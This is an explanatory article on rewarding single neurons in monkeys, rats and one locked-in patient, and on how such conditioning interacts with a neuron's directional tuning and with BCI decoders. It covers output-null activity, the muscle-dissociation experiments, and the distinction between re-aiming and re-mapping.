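# Operant conditioning of neural activity and what happens to a neuron's tuning

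## What does it mean to reward a neuron, and what is its tuning?

In operant conditioning of neural activity, an experimenter rewards an animal or a person for producing a chosen pattern of brain activity. In ordinary operant conditioning, the reward follows an action. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever, for example, presses it more often. Sakurai, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Volitional enhancement of firing synchrony and oscillation by neuronal operant conditioning*, define the neural method as rewarding the activity of a neuron or a group of neurons, whether or not any outward behaviour accompanies it. In the best-known early case, in 1969, Eberhard Fetz rewarded monkeys for pushing one neuron's firing rate above a threshold. Moxon and Foffani (2015), in *Brain-Machine Interfaces beyond Neuroprosthetics*, count that experiment among the founding studies of the brain-computer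 interface (BCI), a device that turns recorded brain activity into the movement of a cursor, a tone or another output. In neurofeedback, a closely related method, the subject sees or hears a measure of their own brain activity and usually earns a reward for changing it.

"Rewarding a neuron" means giving the animal a drop of water when the neuron fires in the way the experimenter has picked. Before the experiment, the neuron may have fired during upward arm movements, for example, and its spikes may have helped produce them. The central question here is whether it still does so once its firing also earns water. The answer depends a good deal on what researchers measure and when.

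### Spikes, rates and recordings

A neuron sends signals as spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and are all nearly the same size, so experimenters count them. The firing rate is the number of spikes in a time window divided by the window's length, so 12 spikes in 400 milliseconds make 30 spikes a second. When the rate has to be estimated in real time, a longer window makes the estimate steadier but delays it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rhesus monkeys learn to control a directional-key inspired brain machine interface*, used a half-second window, averaging the counts from five successive bins of 100 milliseconds.

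The classic instrument is the microelectrode, a fine wire insulated except at its tip. In *On the relations between the direction of two-dimensional arm movements*, Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982) lowered one into a monkey's motor cortex (the part of the cortex most directly involved in producing movement), usually once a day, and had six or seven hours to find and study cells before removing it. Modern electrode arrays stay in place for months. In *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control*, Liu and Schieber (2020) implanted arrays in six cortical areas in each of two monkeys.

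An electrode often picks up several neurons. Software can usually separate them by the shapes of their spikes, but some recordings remain a blend, which is why many papers speak of "units". Zhang and colleagues skipped the separation, so some of their "neurons" are probably two or more neurons combined. Long experiments have a worse problem, because if a different cell drifts close to the electrode between days, the data will look like one neuron whose firing has changed.

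Calcium imaging is the main alternative. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, and a protein added by genetic engineering glows more brightly as the calcium rises, so a microscope can record the activity as light. The signal is slower than the spikes, but with a sharp enough microscope the experimenter can see which cell it comes from and find that cell again. Wide-field imaging measures the summed activity of a patch of cortex rather than individual cells. In *The sensory representation of causally controlled objects*, mice used wide-field signals from two small frontal regions to move a cursor.

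### The closed loop

Arduin, Frégnac and colleagues (2014) used a very simple setup in *Bidirectional control of a one-dimensional robotic actuator by operant conditioning*. They recorded several motor cortex neurons in awake rats with their heads held still, and conditioned them one at a time. The conditioned neuron's firing rate set the speed and direction of a motorised carriage carrying a water bottle, which the rat had to keep in front of its mouth.

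When the neuron fires, a computer applies a decoder, the rule that turns neural activity into the device's output, and the bottle moves. The rat senses where the bottle has gone and drinks if it is close enough. Activity in the rat's brain then changes, including in the conditioned neuron, and the loop repeats. Here the bottle is both feedback and reward. Most other set-ups separate the two, using a cursor on a screen as continuous feedback and giving a drop of juice or water only when the cursor reaches its target.

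A direct neuron is one whose activity the decoder uses. An indirect neuron is one that the experimenter records at the same time but leaves out of the decoder. In a reaching experiment, as Golub, Chase and colleagues (2016) point out in *Brain–computer interfaces for dissecting cognitive processes underlying sensorimotor control*, one often cannot tell whether a recorded neuron projects to the spinal cord or affects the arm only indirectly. In a BCI, the experimenter knows which neurons drive the cursor directly and records all of them. For this reason, Moxon and Foffani call the relation between those neurons and the cursor causal, whereas most recordings can show only a correlation. Millions of other neurons still influence the cursor, but only through the direct ones.

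### The decoder and the changes it cannot register

*Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography* (Hiremath, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes a decoder as a set of weights. A linear decoder multiplies each direct neuron's firing rate by its weight and adds up the products to get, for example, the cursor's horizontal velocity. Some experimenters fit the weights to the neurons' natural relation to arm movement, which lets the animal steer fairly well from the start, while others choose the weights arbitrarily and leave the animal to learn them.

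Liu and Schieber picked four motor cortex units at random and randomly assigned one each to push the cursor right, left, up and down. The computer rescaled each unit's firing rate into an output, then subtracted left from right and down from up to get the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity. With outputs of 2.5 for right and −0.3 for left, the cursor moves right at 2.8 screen units per 10 milliseconds.

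A decoder built on differences has a blind spot. Take two neurons, A and B, and let the cursor's velocity equal A's rate minus B's:

velocity = rate of A − rate of B

If A fires at 30 spikes a second and B at 20, the velocity is 10. If both rise by 15, to 45 and 35, the velocity is still 10. That is an output-null change, a change in neural activity that leaves the decoder's output the same. Raising A by 5 and lowering B by 5 doubles the velocity to 20, so that change is output-potent. Any other change is a mixture of the two. If A alone rises by 10, the change is (+5, +5) plus (+5, −5), and only the second part changes the cursor's velocity.

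Experimenters often want this blind spot. The mice in *The sensory representation of causally controlled objects* had to raise activity in one region relative to the other, so they could not reach the target by raising activity equally in both. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, opposing groups of four units each pushed the cursor in opposite directions. Over about a week of practice, the difference in activity between opposing groups grew in both monkeys, while the sum, which had no effect on the cursor, grew in only one.

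With more neurons, the null part soon becomes larger than the potent part. Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, recorded 85 to 94 units in each of three monkeys, summarised their shared activity in ten dimensions and connected two of these to the cursor, leaving eight in which activity could vary without moving it. The hypothesis that the brain saves energy by using whichever null pattern needs the fewest spikes predicted the observed activity poorly, with an error of about 73% on a scale from 0% (a perfect match) to 100% (a complete mismatch). Null activity varied with the activity that moved the cursor, so it was constrained too.

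Neurons A and B could both gain the same new response to a sound, or both lose an old one, without changing the cursor's movement or the water delivered. The reward depends on the decoder's output, so it does not directly preserve anything else about the neuron.

### Tuning

Tuning is how a neuron's firing rate depends on some variable, such as the direction of a movement, the orientation of a stripe or the animal's place in a room. For movement the standard description comes from Georgopoulos and colleagues. Their monkeys moved a handle from a central point to one of eight lights arranged in a circle, 45° apart. Many cells fired most for one direction, less for its neighbours and least for the opposite one, and a cosine captures the shape:

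rate = baseline + depth × cos(direction − preferred direction)

The baseline is the average rate over all directions. The preferred direction is the movement direction for which the neuron fires most. The modulation depth is how far the rate rises above the baseline at that direction, and falls below it at the opposite one. For a neuron with a baseline of 20 spikes a second, a depth of 10 and a preferred direction of 90° (straight up, if 0° is to the right), the formula gives:

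| Movement direction | Cosine term | Firing rate (spikes a second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90° (up) | 1 | 30 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 27 |
| 0° (right) | 0 | 20 |
| 180° (left) | 0 | 20 |
| 270° (down) | −1 | 10 |

This neuron's firing rate is 20 whether the arm moves left or right, so you can't determine the direction from this neuron alone. You need a population of neurons with different preferred directions.

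To fit the curve, researchers usually rewrite it as baseline + b₁ × cos(direction) + b₂ × sin(direction), which ordinary linear regression can fit. The depth is the square root of b₁² + b₂², and the preferred direction is the angle of the point (b₁, b₂). For the neuron in the table, b₁ is 0 and b₂ is 10. When the depth is close to zero, the point is near the origin and a little noise can change its angle to any value, so an apparent shift in a weakly tuned neuron's preferred direction is weak evidence of a real shift.

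The cosine is an approximation, and it doesn't fit every cell. Georgopoulos and colleagues found 323 cells that were active in their task. The activity of 241 varied in an orderly way with direction, and the cosine described about three quarters of those. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* still calls it a standard model in the field. How to interpret a neuron's cosine tuning is less certain. Arm posture can alter a cell's tuning, and *Towards a circuit mechanism for movement tuning in motor cortex* describes a long debate over whether preferred directions are a basic property of motor cortex or a by-product of how it controls muscles.

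### What a neuron could keep

When someone asks whether a rewarded neuron "keeps its function", "function" might mean the inputs from other cells that make the neuron fire. It might mean what the neuron's firing is correlated with, which a tuning curve shows. Or it might mean what the neuron's spikes cause in other neurons, in muscles and eventually in behaviour.

Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, observe that neuroscientists typically correlate recorded activity with a stimulus or a behaviour, and then commonly take the activity to represent it. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) distinguishes two properties. Activity is "sensitive" to a feature if changes in one are related to changes in the other, and "functional" if it causes a behavioural response. A tuning curve shows that activity is sensitive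 to a feature, but not whether it is functional. It can also leave unclear which feature the neuron is sensitive to. Kalaska, Cohen and colleagues (1989), in *A comparison of movement direction-related versus load direction-related activity*, found that many cells with a preferred movement direction also changed their firing, in much the same graded way, with the direction of a load that pulled on the arm.

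After weeks of conditioning, a neuron could have the same tuning curve for reaching, still firing most at 90°, even if its connections had changed. A new input might excite it whenever a cursor is on the screen, which reaches without a cursor would not reveal. Or its connections towards the spinal cord might have weakened, so that the same spikes now have less effect on the arm.

A BCI also lets the neuron's spikes move a cursor through the computer, while they still travel down the same axon to the same cells as before. The experimenter knows exactly how the spikes affect the cursor but usually knows very little about their natural effect. Studying the natural effect requires stimulating or silencing the neuron and observing how behaviour changes, and Moxon and Foffani regard even this as only an indirect approximation to a causal account.

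### Tuning inside the rewarded task and outside it

Liu and Schieber measured the same neurons in two tasks within about two hours. Each session began with about 200 trials in which the monkey moved the cursor with a joystick. The experimenters then restrained its arm and switched control of the cursor to the BCI. Of the 32 direct neurons in total, 26 had cosine tuning in both tasks, and 25 of these had a significantly different preferred direction in the BCI task. On average, their preferred directions moved closer to the ones that the decoder had assigned to them.

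Nearly three quarters of the indirect neurons in each monkey, which the decoder did not use, also shifted, so the shift alone doesn't show that reward changed the neurons. At least some of the difference must come from the change of task. With a joystick, the hand moves in the direction of the target. With the arm restrained, the hand barely moves, so "direction" in the formula can only mean the direction of the target. The animal may also be solving the task by re-aiming, which means intending a different movement from the one the cursor makes. In that case, the neuron's relation to the intended movement could be unchanged.

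Success in the task also produces some tuning automatically. If a neuron's spikes push the cursor up, that neuron will tend to have fired more on trials when the cursor went up. Zhang and colleagues compared early with late practice inside the rewarded task and found that the preferred directions of direct neurons had moved towards their assigned directions. This is good evidence of learning, but it doesn't show how those neurons fire outside the task, such as when the monkey reaches for a piece of fruit.

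So a measurement outside the task is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the neuron in the table is assigned to push the cursor right, and its preferred direction is 0° during BCI trials after training. If its preferred direction is still 90° in joystick trials, the new tuning is specific to the BCI task and the old tuning has survived alongside it. If it is now 40° in joystick trials, some of the change has carried over. An experimenter with only the joystick data would see no change in the first case and would miss what the neuron was doing to earn the reward. Liu and Schieber compared two tasks on a single day, after a week or more of training, so their comparison cannot show whether the joystick tuning had drifted since training began.

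*Existing function in primary visual cortex is not perturbed*, an experiment in mice, addresses this difficulty by measuring the neurons' responses to striped patterns twice before BCI training and once after it, with the reward spout out of sight and the feedback tone off. The two early sessions show how much tuning varies between sessions without any training, and a change across training has to exceed that variation to count as evidence that training affected tuning.

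Even then, measurements "outside the task" cover only what the experimenter thought to test. Georgopoulos and colleagues found 606 cells related to movements of the shoulder or elbow, and 283 of them were silent in the eight-direction task. Those 283 cells fired when the monkey moved its arm in other ways, such as lifting it or pulling it back.

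## Can an animal learn to fire one chosen neuron?

In his first experiment, reported in *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969), Fetz recorded single neurons in the precentral cortex of awake rhesus monkeys. This strip of brain contains much of the motor cortex. The monkey received a food pellet when the neuron fired at a high rate, and usually also saw or heard a signal that changed with the firing rate. After several training sessions, the monkeys could raise the activity of newly isolated cells by 50 to 500 percent above the rate before reward. A cell that normally fires 10 spikes a second would rise to between 15 and 60.

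The monkeys had practised over several sessions, but the electrode had only just picked up the "newly isolated" cell whose rate they were now raising. At least part of what they had learned in the earlier sessions was therefore a general skill of finding out what makes the current signal go up.

### Food, excitement and feedback

A monkey receiving pellets may become more alert, chew or fidget, and any of these could raise firing in the motor cortex. The feedback signal might also raise firing. Fetz and his co-workers tested these possibilities in two ways in experiments completed by 1973. They gave rewards regardless of the cell's activity, and these generally did not change its firing rate. They also rewarded brief pauses in firing, and monkeys learned to lower the rates of the same cells whose rates they could raise. If food, excitement or feedback were enough to raise firing, the rate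 should have gone up in both cases.

*Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980) adds a comparison neuron. Two monkeys earned rewards for controlling one precentral neuron while the experimenters monitored another in the opposite hemisphere. In 38 complete experiments, both neurons changed their firing when the monkey began the task. As the monkey then gained control of the rewarded neuron, the other showed no significant change. When the experimenters swapped the neurons' roles, the previously rewarded neuron returned to near its baseline. Starting the task therefore has a general effect on motor cortex, which anyone who simply compared firing before and after would mistake for learning.

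However, the comparison neuron was far from the rewarded one. Each hemisphere's motor cortex mainly controls the opposite side of the body, so a monkey could have produced the same result by moving its right arm to fire a left-hemisphere neuron. Checking this requires recording from muscles and nearby cells.

### Neighbouring cells and movements

When Fetz and Baker made such recordings in 1973, cells immediately next to the conditioned neuron tended to fire along with it, as Arduin and colleagues recount, even though those cells had no effect on the reward. When the reward required it, however, monkeys learned to raise the firing rate of one cell while lowering that of another on the same electrode. *Operant conditioning of neural activity in freely behaving monkeys with intracranial reinforcement* (Eaton, Libey and Fetz, 2017) reports that Fetz and Baker's monkeys, which were seated with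 their limbs free, made a variety of movements during rewarded bursts of the same cell.

A neuron fires because other neurons excite it. As Eaton and colleagues point out, a monkey can therefore raise the neuron's firing rate only by also recruiting cells that feed into it, directly or indirectly. "Firing one chosen neuron" describes what earns the reward, but not how many other neurons take part or whether the muscles must take part too.

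### One cell and four muscles

Fetz and Finocchio (1971), in *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity*, tested whether reward could separate a cell's activity from that of the muscles it usually fires with. Their monkey sat with one arm in a cast that had a hinge at the elbow. Fine wires recorded the electrical activity of the biceps and triceps, which bend and straighten the elbow, and of a flexor and an extensor of the wrist. A microelectrode recorded one cell at a time in the motor cortex of the opposite hemisphere. A sensor tracked elbow position when the hinge was free. The hinge could also be locked, so that the monkey could tense its muscles but not move the elbow.

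An electronic circuit decided when the monkey got juice. It computed a weighted sum:

V = a₁ × wrist flexor + a₂ × wrist extensor + a₃ × biceps + a₄ × triceps + a₅ × cell

The circuit accumulated this sum with a time constant of 50 to 100 milliseconds and released juice when the total passed a threshold. A needle on a meter showed the monkey how close the total was to the threshold. The experimenters could set the size and sign of every weight. To reward activity in the biceps alone, they made a₃ positive, gave the other muscles negative weights and set a₅ to zero. They began with settings that rewarded about half of the monkey's bursts of activity, then made the requirement stricter as the monkey improved.

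They followed one cell through a single experiment lasting eight hours:

| What earned juice | What the cell and muscles did |
| --- | --- |
| Bending and straightening the elbow, hinge free | The cell fired with bending, peaking about 100 ms before the biceps |
| Biceps alone, hinge locked | The cell began firing well before the biceps |
| Wrist flexor alone | The cell fired, but less strongly and less consistently |
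| Wrist extensor alone | Almost no cell activity; some wrist flexor activity remained |
| Triceps alone | Relatively little cell activity |
| Bursts of the cell, muscles ignored | Biceps and both wrist muscles contracted as well; the cell peaked 70 ms before the biceps |
| Bursts of the cell with all four muscles silent | The cell fired in bursts with no measurable muscle activity |
| Biceps with the cell silent | Intense biceps bursts, but the cell still fired |

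The monkey needed only about 15 minutes to learn to fire this cell with silent muscles, over roughly 100 rewarded attempts and as many unrewarded ones. Without the last two rows, one would probably conclude that the cell helps to drive the biceps, because the two fired together, the cell first, whether the elbow moved or was locked and whether the juice depended on the muscle or on the cell.

Fetz and Finocchio then tried this with five more cells. In each case, activity in the muscles that had contracted with the cell's bursts dropped by 80 to 100 percent, while the bursts lost little or none of their intensity. All six attempts succeeded, but they all involved one monkey, which had already spent about a month learning the muscle tasks.

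The monkey made the free elbow movements at the end of the day, after it had learned to fire the cell without the biceps. It kept the two separate when rewarded for doing so, but when it bent its elbow freely afterwards, the cell still fired before the biceps, as usual. Free bending wasn't tested earlier that day, so we can't tell whether this relation had weakened.

### What a broken correlation proves

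The experiment rules out some simple explanations of why this cell and the biceps were active together. Because the cell fired when there was no contraction, it can't merely have been responding to the contraction, its firing can't have been enough on its own to contract the biceps, and the two can't have shared an input that always drives both. *Operant Conditioning of Isolated Activity in Specific Muscles and Precentral Cells* (Fetz and Finocchio, 1972) concluded that such correlations may depend as much on which response the experimenter rewards as on any physical connection.

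They also had evidence for this from ordinary muscle tasks. Two of the cells they recorded fired before both biceps and triceps contractions when the elbow was locked. When the elbow could move, the same cells became active before movement in one direction and inactive before movement in the other. Someone who tested only the locked arm would describe these cells quite differently from someone who tested only the free arm.

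The experiment can't show that the cell has no effect on the muscle. The motor neurons in the spinal cord that make the biceps contract add up input from many sources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they need 20 units of excitation, that the cortical cell contributes 3 and that other cells usually contribute 18. The total is 21 and the muscle contracts. If the monkey learns to keep the other cells' contribution down to 5, the total is 8 and the muscle doesn't contract, even though the cortical cell still contributes 3. Fetz and Finocchio accept this. They think a successful separation shows that the relation between cell and muscle is flexible, not that it doesn't exist.

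They also call a consistent correlation in time "necessary but never sufficient" evidence that one thing causes the other. They are right that it is never sufficient, but "necessary" seems too strong given their own result. In the example, the cell pushes the muscle towards contraction every time, yet there is no correlation to observe during the rewarded bursts.

The opposite test, in which the biceps contracts while the cell stays silent, would show whether the muscle can contract without the cell firing. Fetz and Finocchio tried it only twice and documented it once. In that attempt, biceps activity rose by 300 percent and the cell's activity fell by only 10 percent. This may mean that the cell's activity is hard to separate from a strong contraction, but one incomplete result is weak evidence. The monkey had also been working for seven hours and had earned some 3,000 rewards, and Fetz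 and Finocchio suggest that it may have been tired or no longer thirsty.

The monkey could also have been tensing muscles that nobody recorded, such as those in its shoulder, fingers or other arm. Two of the nine cells that Fetz and Finocchio compared with all four recorded muscles had no clear relation to any of them, and the monkey could fire these two cells without any recorded muscle activity. Perhaps no movement was involved, or perhaps these cells were related to a movement that the four pairs of wires could not detect.

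### Does it matter what the neuron was tuned to?

If a monkey fires a neuron by making or intending the movement the neuron is tuned to, strongly tuned neurons should be easier to control. Moritz and Fetz (2011), in *Volitional control of single cortical neurons in a brain–machine interface*, tested this with 246 cells in two monkeys. They used every active cell they could isolate well, whether or not it was related to the wrist.

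Each session began with a wrist task, in which the monkey pushed against a fixed device in eight directions while the experimenters measured the cell's tuning. The cell's firing rate, averaged over half a second, then moved a cursor along a line. The computer randomly chose a target that required either a high or a low rate, and the monkey had to hold the cursor there for a second. General excitement would be of little use, because it would raise the rate even when the target required a low one.

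By Moritz and Fetz's test, 82 cells had significant directional tuning and 164 did not. At their best, the monkeys reached 15.8 targets a minute with the tuned cells and 12.0 with the untuned ones. The strength of a cell's tuning accounted for only 12 percent of the variation in performance between cells. Even that may overstate the importance of tuning, because the display may have been more natural for the tuned cells. The cursor moved in a tuned cell's preferred direction, while the experimenters chose left or right arbitrarily for an untuned cell.

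"Untuned" here means untuned for pushing with the wrist. Some of these cells could have been tuned to other movements, like the cells that were silent in Georgopoulos and colleagues' reaching task. When the monkeys controlled the cursor with a cell, they produced only about 36 percent as much wrist force as in the wrist task, and increases in firing did not accompany changes in that force. The experimenters also watched for general body movements. This evidence makes a hidden wrist movement an unlikely explanation, but it can't exclude every small movement elsewhere, or a movement the monkey only intended.

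The monkeys' control seems to have been fairly specific to the chosen neuron, rather than a rise in activity across the whole area. In 55 cases, Moritz and Fetz recorded a second cell at the same time. The average correlation between the two cells' firing rates was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and the highest was 0.29. However, a single extra cell is a small sample of the neurons nearby.

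The monkeys learned quickly, going from 6.4 targets a minute at the start to 13.3 at their peak, after an average of 24 minutes with each cell. Part of that gain could come from the way it was measured, because Moritz and Fetz compared the first two minutes with the best two, and the best of many periods will usually beat the first even if nothing improves. Other measures support real learning, though. Firing rates at the high targets rose from 29 to 39 spikes a second on average, and the cursor became steadier. Practice also substantially improved control with 27 of the 36 cells that the experimenters could follow over several days. The monkeys found it harder to hold a rate for longer. The experimenters required holds of more than one second with 25 of the cells, and the monkeys could manage three seconds, the longest time tested, with six of them.

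Moritz and Fetz also repeated the wrist task after the cursor task for 199 cells. The tuned cells generally stayed tuned, and practice did not make untuned cells tuned. This fits with the elbow movements at the end of Fetz and Finocchio's day. But practice lasted only 28 minutes on average, and a count of tuned and untuned cells would not show whether a tuned cell's preferred direction had shifted.

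### Monkeys outside the training booth

Eaton and colleagues wanted to reward neural activity while monkeys moved freely in their cages, where a juice tube is impractical. They therefore used small electrical pulses to the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region involved in reward. They first tested the pulses in a wrist task, where three monkeys worked for them at rates comparable to those for fruit sauce.

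For neurons, the experimenters alternated periods in which fast firing triggered the pulses with periods in which it did not, and compared the firing rates. Unlike food, the pulses might excite the motor cortex directly. Before each session, the experimenters gave test pulses at a steady rate and found no significant increase in the recorded cell's firing over the next 200 milliseconds. The neuron experiments had no periods with feedback but no reward, so on their own they can't separate the effect of the pulses from that of the clicks and cursor that came with them.

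The outcomes differed between the booth and the cage:

| Setting | Firing rose with reward | No significant change | Firing fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Booth, 58 cells | 48 | 7 | 3 |
| Booth, 126 sessions | 87 | 30 | 9 |
| Cage, 13 cells | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Cage, 33 sessions | 21 | 11 | 1 |

In the booth, conditioning succeeded in 83 percent of cells and 69 percent of sessions. The rate is higher for cells because Eaton and colleagues often conditioned a cell more than once and counted it as a success if any session had succeeded. The session rate is a better guide to what will happen on a given day.

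The cage results call for more caution. Eaton and colleagues discarded about 70 percent of their attempts in the cage because the equipment had malfunctioned, they had lost the cell's signal or they had chosen unsuitable settings. The first two are ordinary hazards of recording, but deciding which settings were unsuitable is a matter of judgement. If they judged settings unsuitable because a session had failed, the success rate would be too high. The effects were also smaller in the cage, where firing often rose by 13 to 18 percent, while in the booth it could rise to more than five times the unrewarded level.

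To compare the cage and the booth directly, the experimenters conditioned one cell in the cage for about an hour, then moved the monkey to the booth and continued with identical settings. Firing rose significantly in both places, but more strongly in the booth. The main difference was in the firing rate during unrewarded periods, which had a median of 25 spikes a second in the cage and 13 in the booth. A monkey that is climbing and handling food already uses its motor cortex a good deal, which leaves less room for an increase and makes it harder for the monkey to discover which activity is rewarded.

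In one cage session that the experimenters analysed closely, the cell's firing rose briefly when the pulses stopped, then dropped. This resembles ordinary operant behaviour, in which a rat whose lever stops producing food will often press harder for a while before it gives up.

The monkeys still moved in these experiments. In the booth, wrist force often rose and fell with the conditioned cell's firing rate. Eaton and colleagues had chosen cells that were active in the wrist task, and they did not penalise muscle activity, so the monkeys had no reason to keep still. Fetz and Finocchio separated the firing of six cells from muscle activity, but for these cells their monkey likewise kept the recorded muscles quiet only once juice depended on it.

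### A rat's conditioned neuron and its neighbours

Rats can do this too. In *"Master" neurons induced by operant conditioning in rat motor cortex*, Arduin, Frégnac and colleagues (2013) used an earlier version of their moving water bottle. Each time the conditioned neuron's firing rate crossed a threshold, the bottle moved towards the rat, until the rat could reach it to drink. After training, 88 percent of the conditioned neurons raised their activity during trials. The group later gave the total as 17 neurons in eight rats, so about 15 raised their activity and two did not.

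After a trial began, the conditioned neurons fired earlier and more strongly than their unconditioned neighbours. The task didn't require a fast response, though a faster one brought the water sooner. The group calls these cells "master" neurons and argues that they lead a reorganisation of the local network. The timing is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that the conditioned neuron caused its neighbours to fire, because an input from elsewhere could reach the conditioned neuron before the others.

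Selection could also explain some of the difference. In a later paper, the group said they chose neurons with stable recordings, clear signals, a wide range of firing rates and a relation to forelimb movement. These neurons might have responded more strongly than their neighbours before any training. The effect grew over sessions, which is better evidence that reward was responsible. In a later experiment in mice, learning-related changes appeared only in the conditioned cell.

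Two studies suggest possible reasons why conditioning fails for some neurons. Ego-Stengel, Arduin and colleagues (2013), in *Operant conditioning of single units in rat motor cortex allows graded control*, found that the firing of successfully conditioned neurons became more variable just before a trial began, but only early in conditioning. That would make sense if the rat learns by trial and error, because a neuron with a more variable rate gives it more chances to hit on a rate that earns a reward. The type of neuron may also matter. Garcia-Garcia, Marquez-Chin and Popovic (2020), in *Operant conditioning of motor cortex neurons reveals neuron-subtype-specific responses*, divided rat neurons into those that fire in bursts and those that don't, and found that the response to conditioning depended on the type.

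The two-way task, in which the rat has to hold the bottle in place, was much harder. Seven of the 17 neurons went on to it, and all seven controlled the bottle well enough to give the rat more drinking time than expected by chance. They had already passed the earlier stages, so their success is weak evidence of how a randomly chosen neuron would do. Training for one neuron took up to three months, counted from the first handling of the rat, and at first the computer helped by nudging the bottle towards the rat's mouth.

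The surrounding neurons also changed their firing, but less. To test whether any of them could have controlled the bottle as well, Arduin and colleagues applied the bottle's control rule to the neighbours' recorded activity and calculated where the bottle would have gone. The conditioned neuron gave better control. One would expect some advantage even in a group of very similar cells, because the rat had been correcting the conditioned neuron's activity in response to the real bottle and had received no such feedback about the neighbours.

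### A locked-in man

Kennedy and Cervantes (2022), in *Recruitment and Differential Firing Patterns of Single Units During Conditioning*, worked with a man who was "locked in", meaning conscious but mute and almost completely paralysed. He answered questions by rolling his eyes up or down. An electrode in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech recorded 20 units at once. He listened to a tone for 20 seconds and then sang it in his head for 10, with a 10-second rest for comparison.

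In the first session, the man received no feedback. In the second, four days later, he heard a brief tone whenever one chosen unit fired. Three days after that, the tone also became louder as the unit fired faster. He received no juice or other separate reward, so any reinforcement came from the sound itself or his wish to do well. Kennedy and Cervantes report that the firing patterns became more regular from session to session and that units he could not hear began firing along with the chosen one.

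This is weak evidence that he learned to control the chosen unit. Kennedy and Cervantes judged the change from the shape of plotted firing rates and reported no statistical test. Feedback always came after the session without feedback, so practice or drift in the recording could have produced the same trend. They also define conditioning as a non-random firing rate during an active task, which a neuron involved in singing could show without any learning. They say in one place that "some" of the other units joined in, and in another that all 19 did. Kennedy discloses that he owns 98 percent of Neural Signals, the company behind the work.

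Kennedy and Cervantes present their work as the first conditioning of single units in a person with a brain-to-computer implant. That claim is open to dispute, since Moritz and Fetz had already cited work from 2006 as showing that people can change the activity of a single cell when they see its firing rate. Unlike a monkey or rat, the man in the experiment could report what he was doing. He was singing, as Kennedy and Cervantes had asked him to, and they did not test whether he could fire the unit any other way.

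## When a rewarded neuron's tuning shifts, has the neuron changed or the animal's aim?

The shifts in preferred direction that Liu and Schieber found could have come from changes in individual neurons or from re-aiming, which leaves each neuron's relation to the intended movement unchanged. Experiments can distinguish the two by making the decoder misread some of the direct neurons but not others. Re-aiming should affect both groups equally, while changes in individual neurons should be larger in the misread group, because those neurons cause the errors.

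### The population vector

The main experiments of this kind used a decoder called the population vector. Each direct neuron pushes the cursor along its own preferred direction, with a strength that depends on how far its firing rate is from baseline:

push = (rate − baseline) / modulation depth

The neuron in the earlier tuning table prefers upward movements (90°) and has a baseline of 20 spikes a second and a depth of 10. Its push is 1 at 30 spikes a second, which moves the cursor up, and −1 at 10 spikes a second, which moves it down. The computer adds up the pushes of all the neurons, multiplies the sum by the number of dimensions and divides it by the number of neurons. The result is the population vector, and a speed factor converts it into the cursor's velocity.

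Four neurons that prefer right, up, left and down illustrate this. If the monkey intends to move right, the cosine formula gives them pushes of 1, 0, −1 and 0. The left-preferring neuron's push is negative, so it also moves the cursor right. The pushes add up to two units to the right, and multiplying by the number of dimensions (two) and dividing by the number of neurons (four) gives a vector of length 1 pointing right. If the monkey intends to move at 30°, the pushes are 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5, and the vector points at 30°.

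### A decoder that misreads some neurons

Suppose the experimenter picks a quarter of the neurons at random and rotates their decoder directions by 90° anticlockwise. A neuron in this group that fires most for movements to the right now pushes the cursor up.

The monkey intends to move right. If the preferred directions within each group are evenly spread, the three quarters of neurons that the decoder still reads correctly contribute 0.75 to the right, and the misread quarter contributes 0.25 upwards. The cursor therefore veers by arctan(0.25/0.75), or 18.4°, and the vector's length shrinks to √(0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.79. With half of the neurons misread, the contributions are 0.5 to the right and 0.5 upwards, so the cursor veers by 45° and the length is 0.71.

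The monkey sees a cursor that goes off to one side and moves too slowly. Nothing on the screen shows which neurons are responsible.

### Re-aiming, re-weighting and re-mapping

Jarosiewicz, Chase and colleagues (2008), in *Functional network reorganization during learning in a brain-computer interface paradigm*, describe three ways of correcting the error.

When half of the neurons are misread, a monkey can move the cursor right by re-aiming 45° clockwise of the target. The cursor then goes straight to the target, but still at 0.71 of its normal speed, because the two groups of neurons still push it at right angles to each other.

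No neuron has changed its relation to the intended movement, but the plot of firing against target direction looks different. For the neuron that prefers 90°, it changes like this:

| Target | Where the monkey aims | Rate before | Rate with full re-aiming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | −45° | 20 | 13 |
| 90° | 45° | 30 | 27 |
| 135° | 90° | 27 | 30 |
| 180° | 135° | 20 | 27 |

The neuron now fires most for the target at 135°, so its preferred direction seems to have shifted by 45°. Every other neuron, misread or not, would seem to shift by the same amount. If only a quarter of the neurons were misread, full re-aiming would make every neuron seem to shift by 18.4°.

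Re-weighting means reducing the modulation of the misread neurons so that they push the cursor less. If their modulation disappeared, the cursor would go straight, but only the remaining neurons would drive it.

In re-mapping, the misread neurons change their tuning to match how the decoder uses them. A neuron that fired most for rightward movement but now pushes the cursor up would come to fire most when the monkey intends to move up. Re-mapping is the only one of the three strategies that restores both the cursor's direction and its speed without requiring any neuron to modulate its firing more strongly than before.

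| Complete correction by | Misread neurons | Correctly read neurons | Cursor speed (a quarter misread; half misread) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-aiming | Apparent shift of 18.4° or 45° | The same apparent shift | 0.79; 0.71 |
| Re-weighting | Modulation depth falls to zero | No change | 0.75; 0.50 |
| Re-mapping | Preferred direction shifts by 90° | No change | 1; 1 |

One neuron's response to one target isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because a misread neuron that prefers 0° would fire less for a target at 0° under any of them. The experimenter has to compare the two groups' tuning across all the targets.

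The three also differ in what the brain has to work out. To re-aim, the monkey only needs to notice which way the cursor goes wrong. To re-weight or re-map, the brain has to identify the misread neurons. This is a credit assignment problem, which means working out which neurons or synapses were responsible for a reward.

### Mostly re-aiming in the motor cortex

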